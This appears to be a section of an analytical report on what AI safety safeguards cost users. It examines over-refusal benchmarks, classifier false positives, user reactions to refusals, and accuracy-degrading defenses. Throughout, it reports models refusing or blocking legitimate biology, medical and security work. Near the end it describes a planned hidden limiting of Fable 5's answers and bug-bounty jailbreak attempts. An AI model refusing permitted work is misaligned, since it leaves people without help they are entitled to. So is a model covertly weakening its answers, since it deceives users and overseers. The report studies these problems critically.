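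Verification can still make misuse less likely. A criminal who uses a real name is easier to catch, and one who needs a false identity or a stolen account has to do more work before trying the model. Labs can also watch a few thousand verified accounts much more closely than the general public. But the benefit depends on monitoring that many users dislike, so a lab that gives verified users complete privacy loses part of what makes them safer to trust.

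### People who would never apply

Trusted access can do very little for people whom a safeguard blocks by mistake during everyday use. A nurse asking about an overdose or a programmer fixing an ordinary bug needs the standard model to classify the question as harmless, not access to a model for dangerous work.

These people may not know that a verification program exists, and it often wouldn't cover them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't help the nurse. Anthropic's life sciences program is for research and development. No program exists for patients, or for parents worried about something their child has swallowed.

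Applying for verification would seldom be worth the time for users who are rarely blocked. If an application takes an hour and each wrongful block wastes two minutes, a user has to avoid 30 blocks to recover that time. A malware analyst might do so in a week, but someone blocked once a month would need two and a half years, by which time the lab would probably have replaced the model and its classifiers.

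Trusted access could leave unverified users worse off. Professionals are best able to explain why a block is mistaken, but once they can bypass the filter, they have less reason to complain about it.

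## How often legitimate requests are blocked

A rate of wrongful blocks means little unless one knows which requests were counted. In a December 2025 trial, Anthropic's two-stage classifiers flagged 0.05% of the queries people sent to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a small test described on an unsigned web page, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, Fable 5 blocked 36% of a set of harmless exam questions. The classifiers followed different rules, but the requests also differed. Anthropic counted everything its users asked, and most people never ask about weapons. The tester chose mainly science subjects, several of them close to the topics that Fable 5's classifiers covered.

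### Requests, sessions and users

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of benign requests and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a session of n requests at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 4.9% for 50 requests and 18% for 200. A coding agent can easily make 200 requests in an afternoon, because every file it reads or command it runs can lead to another request.

Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, doesn't show what share of requests was affected, because that also depends on session length. A classifier that interrupts 5% of sessions flags about 0.1% of requests if every session has 50 requests, but about 0.5% if every session has 10.

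In practice, a classifier's errors cluster by subject, and most people ask about the same few subjects day after day. A single file of attack code can also trigger a classifier every time an agent rereads it. In the invented example below, 10,000 users each send 100 requests a month, and a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of the million requests.

| Measure | Errors fall at random | Errors all fall on 20 virologists |
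|---|---|---|
| Share of all requests blocked | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Users blocked at least once | About 950 | 20 |
| Blocks per affected user | About 1 | 50 |
| Share of the virologists' requests blocked | 0.1% | 50% |

The overall rate is the same in both columns. The clustered errors look better when measured by users affected, because they reach 0.2% of users instead of 9.5%, but the product barely works for those 20 people. Only the rate within their field shows this problem.

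Whether a request is refused still depends partly on chance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined logs from 15 models in two public collections of conversations and found that the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. A virologist who is refused may therefore get an answer by asking again, at least when the refusal came from the model rather than a classifier.

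### Prompts written to look harmful

Most published over-refusal rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. Ordinary prompts rarely cause refusals, so researchers write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), and others concern violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, so that a model can't score well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original built-in instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused 24 of the 25 that mentioned violence or crime in a safe setting such as a game. Without those instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%,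 mostly questions about fictional characters' private details, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) measures how often models refuse harmless prompts written by a language model. A model with few safety restrictions wrote toxic requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five harmless versions meant to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the rewrites were safe, which left 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of these were chosen as a hard subset because at least three leading models had refused them. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the hard subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8% and GPT-4o 6.7%. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts generally refused more of the safe ones too.

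Choosing prompts this way can also magnify labeling mistakes. Cui and colleagues work through an example in which about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are still toxic, though they think the true share is lower. At 1.8%, 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts would be toxic, which is more prompts than the hard subset contains. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so even a much smaller share could put many of them in the hard subset, where a correct refusal would count as an error.

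An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced PHTest, a set of 3,260 prompts generated by software, in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*. The software builds each prompt in steps, looking for continuations that read naturally and make a chosen model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. An and colleagues limited how strongly the software favored refusals, because favoring them too strongly produced requests that really were harmful. They labeled 2,069 of the prompts harmless and the other 1,191 controversial, since a lab might want its model to refuse the latter. Claude 3 Opus refused 21% of the harmless prompts and 47% of the controversial ones.

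Newer models do much better on the oldest of these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports results from several benchmarks run on six models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a more recent benchmark. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Testing the model without the classifier would have missed most of those blocks.

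If the same models can refuse under 3% of one set of harmless prompts and up to 45% of another, the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Researchers have a reason to keep making the prompts more provocative, because a test that every model passes is no longer informative. *EVOREFUSE* (2025), for example, includes instructions for a language model to add context that makes a harmless request seem possibly harmful.

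None of these rates measures how often ordinary requests are blocked. Cui and colleagues say that a random sample of natural prompts yields very few refusals, and that the full set of 80,000 is a better guide to normal use than the hard subset. How often a person is wrongly blocked also depends on how many of their requests resemble the benchmark's prompts, which the benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose a system blocks 24% of prompts like those in the hard subset, roughly the total for Opus 5. If 1 in 1,000 of a person's requests resembles them, the system wrongly blocks 0.024% of that person's requests. If 1 in 5 does, as might be true of a nurse on a poison hotline, it wrongly blocks nearly 5%.

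### Ordinary conversations

Replaying real prompts is one way to get closer to ordinary use. The developers of Beam, a model anyone can download, tested it on 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 2.3% of them, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

These rates probably overstate over-refusal. The collection's creators removed toxic prompts, but Beam's developers warn that some harmful ones may remain, and refusing those would be correct. The test also used only single English messages, so it doesn't measure refusal rates in long conversations or agent tasks.

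Beam answered fewer harmless requests on sensitive subjects than comparable models did, but its WildChat results were similar to theirs. A model can therefore have a normal overall refusal rate and still frustrate people who work on sensitive subjects.

### Defenders at a student competition

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 exchanges from the competition, each with one request and one reply. They treated every request as legitimate because the organizers had authorized the exercise.

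Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the legitimate requests they were given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusal rates also varied greatly by task. Because the models are from 2024, these rates are weak evidence about current products.

| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
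| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for certain phrases, such as "I'm unable to". To check this method, three of them read 200 replies. They found refusals in 35%, whereas the search had found them in 50%. The two methods agreed on 80% of the replies, which implies that about a third of the refusals counted by the search weren't refusals.

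Some of the search phrases, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", might also appear in a helpful explanation of a piece of malware. The search may therefore have overcounted most on the kinds of task where the reported rates are high.

The same problem may affect the results on wording. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained an offensive term such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But vocabulary alone didn't explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict refusals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that checked only for offensive terms and mentions of authorization scored 0.572.

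Refusals also clustered among similar requests, as one would expect if subject matter drives them. Campbell and colleagues compared each request with the ten most similar ones. The models refused 32.7% of these similar requests when they had refused the original, compared with 12.3% when they had answered it.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorization, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the others. The refusal rate was 50% when a request contained both an offensive term and a mention of authorization, but that figure is very unreliable because the published rates imply that only about ten requests contained both.

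Honest users may mention authorization mainly when they know a request sounds bad, which could explain part of the difference. To isolate the effect of the mention itself, Campbell and colleagues had a language model remove it from the refused requests, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they resubmitted only refused requests, so the rate couldn't have risen, and some of those requests might have succeeded unchanged on a second try. They suggest that because attackers often falsely claim to have permission, models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

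### Exam questions put to Fable 5

The 36% figure at the start of this section comes from 120 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. The unnamed tester took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects and told Fable 5 to reply with only the letter of the answer.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
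| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and another was about how quickly the body replenishes an energy store after intense exercise. A one-letter answer to either seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the test setup wasn't causing the blocks.

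The exact percentages deserve little weight. Even if Fable 5 blocked 18% of all such questions in a subject, a sample of 15 would contain no blocks about one time in 20. The gap between virology and high-school biology could also be due to chance. The overall rate also depends on which subjects the tester chose. It could have been 0% with only subjects like philosophy, or close to 100% with only high-school biology.

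The page is undated, but its results fit the classifiers Fable 5 launched with in June 2026. It says it is a snapshot and that Anthropic could change the classifiers at any time. The same test should produce far fewer blocks after the August rewrite of the biology classifier.

The general pattern is much more believable than the percentages, because it fits Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology queries at launch. The zero for computer security is compatible with the complaints from security professionals, because the exam tested knowledge of security, while at least one complaint came from someone who had asked Fable 5 to write secure code.

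### Biology research

Biologists ran into frequent refusals even before Fable 5. For *RefusalBench* (2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set poses the same kind of task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. In May 2026, they sent each request five times to each of 19 models.

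Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the requests about human proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Three earlier Claude models refused about a third, and the other 13 models refused 6% or fewer. Three of the most permissive models also answered nearly all of a separate set of prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, so a low refusal rate wasn't always a sign of good judgment. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the benign requests from the riskiest ones, refusing 3% of the benign requests and 81.7% of the riskiest.

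Even within protein design, refusal rates varied by task. The Claude models refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of those to design an enzyme. Almost all of their refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think a filter applying a fixed policy explains this pattern better than a model judging each case, so they attribute the rates to Anthropic's service as a whole and not to its models alone.

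The measured refusal rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Overall, the models refused 20% of the benign requests, but the total rises to about 38% if it includes replies that gave only part of the answer or avoided the question. In a smaller check with four versions of the introductory instructions, the refusal rates of models from companies other than Anthropic varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, depending on the model. The same model could therefore have very different refusal rates in two apps.

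Some models refuse to help with biosecurity. In a screening test reported in *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 benign biological sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed them all. Sonnet 5 also refused 57 of the 100 sequences that stood in for toxins, and Opus 4.8 refused 71. Those refusals are a problem too, because a tool that screens for toxins has to examine such sequences.

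### What the labs' figures leave out

Outsiders can test a model on their own prompts, but only the lab can see how often it blocks real users. Anthropic and OpenAI have released useful figures, but none of them directly measures how often legitimate requests are blocked. Anthropic's session figure for Fable 5 includes every session in which the classifiers intervened, whether or not the request was benign. OpenAI's over-refusal rates in biology come from test prompts. Anthropic's refusal rates for its recent models leave out blocks by the classifiers. In Jordan's test of Opus 5, the classifiers blocked nearly three times as many prompts as the model itself refused.

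A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If biology questions triggered a fallback in 4% of sessions when Fable 5 launched, the 85% cut that Anthropic announced in August would lower the rate to 0.6%. If the starting rate was 1%, the same cut would lower it to 0.15%.

None of these figures measures how blocks are distributed among users. A lab could publish the share of users who were blocked at least ten times in a month and what they were asking about. It could also have experts review a random sample of blocked requests and estimate how many were benign. The experts would sometimes misjudge a user's intent, but their estimate would be more informative than a total that mixes correct blocks with mistakes.

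### Who gets blocked most

Judging from the available tests, people who work on or study biology seem the most likely to have legitimate requests blocked, followed by security professionals. Patients and health workers may run into the same blocks, since Fable 5 blocked more than half of the medical exam questions. People who mostly ask about mathematics or philosophy are much less likely to be blocked.

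It is harder to say whether people who write in languages other than English face more refusals, because Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest in English and Beam excludes prompts in any other language. A classifier trained on few harmless medical questions in Swahili, for example, might wrongly block more of them, and neither test would detect this.

XSTest includes nonsensical questions about real groups, such as why gay people can't travel through time. Llama 2 fully refused 16% of these and partly refused another 24%. These rates measure how a model reacts to a group's name in a question, not whether it treats members of the group differently. But people who often write about their own religion or sexuality use such words more than others do, so a filter that wrongly blocks questions containing them could block more of these people's requests, even with no information about who they are.

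## What blocks and weaker answers cost users

The smallest loss from a wrongful block is the time it takes to ask again, perhaps several times. In the chat logs that Kireyev analyzed, GPT-4 Turbo refused the same request for a fan-fiction episode of Disney's *Encanto* nine times and answered it once.

Many people keep trying after a refusal. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated the request or pushed it further. Some of these people were probably trying to misuse the model, since 17.3% of the non-empty messages used jailbreak-style tactics. Kireyev counted the retries but didn't time them, so the two minutes per block assumed in the first section is still a guess.

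Rewording is little help when a classifier objects to the subject itself. The user then gets a weaker answer or none at all.

### Answers from a weaker model

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, independent testers had to decide how to score the requests its classifiers blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Vals AI, a testing company, scored the model once with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the blocked requests and once with every block counted as a failure.

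| Test | Score with Opus 4.8 answering blocked questions | Score with blocks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a range of economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index hardly changed, presumably because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers. On the science questions, Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

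The two GPQA scores give a rough idea of how much users lose when Fable falls back to Opus. They differ by 37.6 points, the share of questions that Opus got right after the classifiers blocked Fable. With fallback, the score was 93.18%, so even a perfect model would have scored less than 7 points higher. On questions like these, someone using the Claude app lost very little, but a developer who hadn't set up a fallback got no answer to more than a third of them.

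Users lose little from fallback on exam questions, because Opus is already very good at them. The gap is much wider in difficult security work. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test described earlier, the model underlying Fable got about twice as far as Opus. Anthropic says that Fable scores about the same as Opus wherever its classifiers trigger, so a security professional would lose most of that improvement. Users therefore lose the most from fallback on the abilities that have improved most, which tend to be the ones Anthropic is most worried about.

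Results on long tasks were also worse when the safeguards diverted work from Fable to Opus. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks with checkable results, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable did entirely by itself and 17.6% for tasks with diverted work.

The diverted tasks may simply have been harder than the others. Many were science tasks that the classifiers had flagged as cybersecurity or biology, and Fable might have done badly on them even if they had not been diverted. Results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provide a rough check. It apparently passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable did alone and 24.0% of the whole set, which suggests that the diverted tasks were no harder for it than the others. They could still have been harder for Claude models.

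The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but its overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted. The five-point gap is only a reasonable first guess at how much fallback worsens results in agent work.

### Stopped agent tasks

A switch of models is easy to miss when an agent works alone. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work. A programmer who didn't check the logs might blame a sudden drop in quality on their own instructions.

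A block could end the task for software that called Fable directly. The expected loss of time grows faster than the length of the task. Suppose a safeguard has a 1% chance of stopping an agent in any given hour, and the agent then has to start over. A one-hour task has a 1% chance of wasting about half an hour, for an average loss of 0.3 minutes. A ten-hour task has nearly a 10% chance of wasting about five hours, for an average loss of almost half an hour, which is more than ninety times as much.

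An agent that saves its progress loses much less, because it can resume from the last saved point unless the same file triggers the block again.

### Abandoned work and lost customers

Some people give up after a refusal. It is hard to measure how many do so because of the refusal, since people who ask risky questions are more likely to leave early whatever the model does. To account for this, Kireyev compared nearly identical prompts that the same model had refused in some cases and answered in others, then checked whether the user sent another message.

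Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev adjusted the figures to compare similar cases, the difference shrank to about 3 points, which could have been due to chance.

Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points for two later versions.

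The loss also depended on who was asking. The loss from a GPT-4o refusal was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic, but only 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. People who ask for risky things may expect a refusal and have a second attempt ready.

These figures are the best available evidence that refusals drive people away, but they don't directly measure harm to benign users. Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. Some of those requests were surely harmful, and a lab would want some of the users who made them to leave. We also can't tell from the logs whether a person who left had found the answer elsewhere or had given up on something important. The conversations come from free research sites, where many users were enthusiasts testing the models.

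Leaving a conversation is also different from leaving a product. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. Those numbers probably don't apply to AI safeguards, because a customer who wants to check a balance has less reason to persist than a programmer who has built a workflow around Claude.

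Users lose little by switching if another model is about as good. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Fable once Fable's diverted tasks were included. But for some work, such as testing a particular model, there is no good substitute. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because it would have had to let Anthropic keep its private test questions for 30 days. That data-retention safeguard prevented useful work even though no classifier had blocked anything.

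### How people react to refusals

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, offers some evidence of how much users dislike refusals. Kireyev summarizes a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch, who used about 50,000 of these votes. Models won 36% of their comparisons when they gave an ordinary answer and 8% when they refused on ethical grounds. Pasch didn't adjust for differences between the prompts, and the Koala result shows how misleading that can be. Voting against an answer is also a much weaker reaction than canceling a subscription.

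Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, ran a more controlled test, in which 480 people gave 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies. Each participant saw neutral questions, such as a request for classic jokes, along with an imagined reason for asking. The reason might be harmless (collecting jokes for a coffee table book) or malicious (finding jokes to offend people with). The chatbot either answered fully or used one of four kinds of refusal:

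- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- an offer of related but safer information
- "partial compliance", which sounds cooperative but is too vague to act on

Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals worst. Partial compliance lowered their ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive they imagined made almost no difference, and those playing someone malicious still preferred full answers.

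Zheng and colleagues conclude that labs should work more on the wording of refusals and less on detecting intent. Better wording takes little effort and is probably worthwhile. But the participants didn't need the answers they rated, so a vague reply about removing a computer virus might get a good rating even if it wouldn't help someone remove one. The researchers define partial compliance as containing no statement that the model is refusing, so some participants may have rated it highly because they didn't notice that anything was missing.

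Another experiment gives more reason to doubt that satisfaction is a good measure of what users lose. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 AI responses each. Some were correct, some were false, and most groups also saw refusals. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers ranked in between, even though participants rated them as less accurate than the correct ones.

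The refusals in that experiment were due to missing knowledge, not safety concerns, so people might react differently to a safety block. Still, a lab that adjusted its safeguards to maximize user ratings could easily end up replacing honest refusals with bad answers.

Nahar and colleagues also found that an explanation made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. So a virologist who is refused every day probably won't appreciate being told why.

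The wording of a refusal can make it worse for someone with a legitimate question, who not only loses the answer but is also accused of asking for something wrong. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models word their refusals and found that 70% of the reasons given were ethical, while 23% of refusals gave no reason. Models typically criticized the request and seldom apologized or hedged.

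### Defenses that weaken ordinary answers

A defense can also make answers worse without blocking them. Like the limits on conversation length discussed earlier, this affects people who never ask about anything dangerous.

The evidence comes mostly from tests of research defenses on older or smaller models. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested seven defenses on seven models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo. In the worst case, Llama 2's accuracy on 570 exam questions fell from 31% to 2%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 77% to 82% with two of the defenses, possibly because they led it to reason at greater length.

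One defense in that study adds an example of a refused harmful request to the user's prompt. With it, Llama 2 refused 91% of a set of borderline prompts, up from 46%. The researchers read the replies and found that the model was refusing the example, not the user's request.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) made a broader comparison, testing 11 defenses on six small open models and measuring accuracy, refusals and the computation required. The results for one of the models, Mistral 7B, show how differently the defenses behave.

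| Defense | Math problems solved | Health questions answered correctly | Everyday safe requests fully refused | Unsafe requests accepted | Time per answer, compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 42% | 2.0% | 28.0% | 1.0 |
| Perplexity filter (rejects unusual-looking text) | 55% | 42% | 43.3% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
| LlamaGuard (a second model checks the answer) | 55% | 14% | 2.0% | 25.5% | 1.0 |
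| PriorityGoal (instructions put safety before helpfulness) | 48% | 16% | 0% | 10.6% | 0.8 |
| Intention Analysis (the model first works out what the user wants) | 1% | 24% | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0.8 |
| Self-Defend (the model first checks the request for harm) | 1% | 10% | 67.7% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| SmoothLLM (the model processes several altered copies of the request) | 44% | 41% | 3.5% | 27.5% | 6.1 |

Defenses that made the model examine the request first tended to reduce accuracy the most. Self-Defend stopped the most unsafe requests on five of the six models, but it also made Mistral refuse two-thirds of everyday requests and left it almost unable to do math. Intention Analysis hurt Mistral's math just as badly but hardly changed how often it refused outright, so a lab that monitored only refusal rates would have missed the problem.

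The effects varied widely between models, so a developer can't assume that a defense that worked well on one model will be harmless on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, Self-Defend didn't change the math score, while PriorityGoal cut it from 81% to 8%. The scores don't separate wrong answers from missing ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals. That would explain how LlamaGuard, which only checks finished answers, could cut Mistral's health score by two-thirds.

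In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the perplexity filter refused 42% to 45% of everyday requests on every model, compared with less than 3% without it, and stopped hardly any additional unsafe ones. These results make it strange that they recommend the filter as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, on the grounds that it preserves accuracy and adds little computation. Because the filter searches for unusual text, it may flag the fragments and typos that real users send, which neatly written exam questions don't contain. A perplexity filter caused no extra refusals in the earlier study by Mai and colleagues, where the prompts were tidier.

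Zhang and colleagues measured safety with openly worded unsafe requests, not jailbreaks, so their results probably understate how much protection SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter provide. Both were designed against disguised attacks, especially those that add strings of odd characters.

SmoothLLM was the slowest defense. It took about six times as long as an undefended model on all six models, and used about six times as much energy. Mai and colleagues put its average delay at only 0.83 seconds, though they didn't measure time precisely. Even at that rate, someone who gets 20 answers a day would lose about 17 seconds a day, compared with one second in Herley's example.

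LlamaGuard added almost no delay, but it increased the text that Mistral's system processed for each request from 41 tokens to 622. A company that pays by the token would pay more for each request. Intention Analysis and PriorityGoal made Mistral faster because its answers were shorter, but the added speed doesn't help users if the answers are also wrong.

Frontier labs mostly rely on trained classifiers, and their models are much larger, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to Claude or ChatGPT. For example, Anthropic's two-stage classifiers added only about 1% to computing costs. But outsiders can measure a loss of accuracy only by comparing a model with and without its safeguards, and labs rarely give them both versions.

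### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic briefly planned to weaken some answers on purpose. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the system card described a safeguard for requests for help with frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. The company worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might take fewer precautions.

This safeguard would keep users on Fable without notifying them, whereas users would see a notice when Fable's other new classifiers sent a request to Opus. According to the original text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic would make Fable less effective in ways users couldn't see. It might alter the user's prompt, steer the model by adjusting its internal activations as it worked, or make small changes to the model itself. Fable would otherwise still respond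 helpfully.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the passage quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Press accounts of the policy differ. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the policy as a silent switch to a less capable model, which the original text specifically ruled out.

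The Interconnects writer, who builds AI models, called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned" and no longer trusted Fable for that work. The writer accepted Anthropic's right to use visible filters, even overly sensitive ones, and asked why the company hadn't used one here. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down AI development, it should stop using its best model to develop AI and let everyone else have it.

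Within two days, Anthropic apologized, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic kept the restriction, partly on national security grounds. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of blocks. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate but the secrecy a serious mistake.

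Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. A visible safeguard needs a wider margin because people can reword a request until the notice goes away, and so learn where the limits are.

That argument is based on how many people a safeguard affects and leaves out how much each of them loses. A user who sees a block can reword the request, try another model or complain, but a user who doesn't know the model is being limited carries on. If a researcher spends two weeks testing a new training method with Fable's help, and the hidden limits make the code slightly worse, the researcher may conclude that the method doesn't work. That would waste the two weeks and could mean abandoning a good idea.

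Hidden limits also burden users whose answers they don't weaken. Suppose 1,000 developers work close to the restricted area and the safeguard affects ten of them. None of the 1,000 can tell whether they are among the ten, so all of them have reason to check Fable's work more carefully. If each spends an extra hour checking, 990 of the 1,000 hours are spent by developers whose answers were never weakened. Anthropic's figure of 0.03% of traffic wouldn't include any of that time.

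Users would struggle to detect such a loss. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, and users could easily blame a weak one on bad luck or a badly written prompt. People also can't report false positives they don't know about, so Anthropic would have lost one of its main ways of finding mistakes. Its claim of very few false positives would have been hard for anyone to check. Anthropic did disclose the policy, though in a 319-page document. Without that disclosure, the weakened answers might have gone unnoticed indefinitely.

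### Delayed patches and discoveries

None of these studies measures the losses that would matter most, such as a software flaw that stays unpatched for an extra month or a treatment that reaches patients a year late. The experiments use exam questions and ratings, and Kireyev's analysis ends with the user's next message.

Even if such losses are very rare, they could outweigh all the small ones. Two minutes of a user's time is worth about 50 cents at the rate Herley used. Suppose one wrongful block in 100,000 delays a patch long enough for attackers to do $1 million of damage. That adds $10 to the average cost of a wrongful block, about 20 times the value of the lost time. Nobody knows whether the real frequency is one in 100,000, one in a thousand or practically zero.

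A lab could measure how blocks affect users by answering some blocked requests at random and tracking what the users do next. Kireyev points out that this raises an ethical problem, because the lab would have to answer risky requests it would normally refuse. A safer study could use trusted access programs. The lab could compare how quickly security teams fix flaws before and after they are approved for access, with teams still waiting for a decision as a comparison group. The labs already know the approval dates, and many organizations record when they found and fixed each flaw. A similar study in biology would take much longer, because a promising experiment can take years to lead to a treatment.

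## How much misuse the safeguards prevent

A lab can easily count the requests its safeguards block, but it is much harder to find out how many attacks those blocks prevented. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier blocks 1,000 harmful requests in a month, all from the same 100 people. Seventy of them get the same help from another model or a search engine, and the other 30 give up. Of the people who give up, 27 would have failed at a later step even with the answer they wanted. The remaining three would each have carried out an attack, so the 1,000 blocks prevented three attacks.

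The number of blocked attempts can also understate the benefit. Some criminals hear that a model refuses this kind of work and never try using it, so they don't appear in the lab's logs.

People who argue about safeguards often run four quantities together, although the evidence for them differs a great deal.

| Quantity | Best available evidence | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | Tests by hired or volunteer attackers | The share blocked in real traffic |
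| Attackers who give up | Almost none | Nearly everything |
| Attackers who get the same help elsewhere | Tests of rival models, individual cases | What share of blocked attackers do this |
| Harm that therefore does not happen | Trials of how much a model helps people | How many attacks would have succeeded |

Even the recall of a working classifier is uncertain, because a lab can't count the harmful requests it failed to notice.

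### How hard the safeguards are to beat

Labs have put most of their effort into measuring robustness, meaning how well a safeguard holds up against people trying to get past it. Participants in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made partial progress toward one. At the end of June, Anthropic said that nobody had found one yet. A thousand hours is a lot for a bounty, but a state could easily assign ten people to work full time, and they would reach that total in less than three weeks.

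Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks getting through fell by about four-fifths. This measures the model's own refusals, so the full system should do better. But a lab can train a model against attacks it already knows, and new ones will probably succeed more often.

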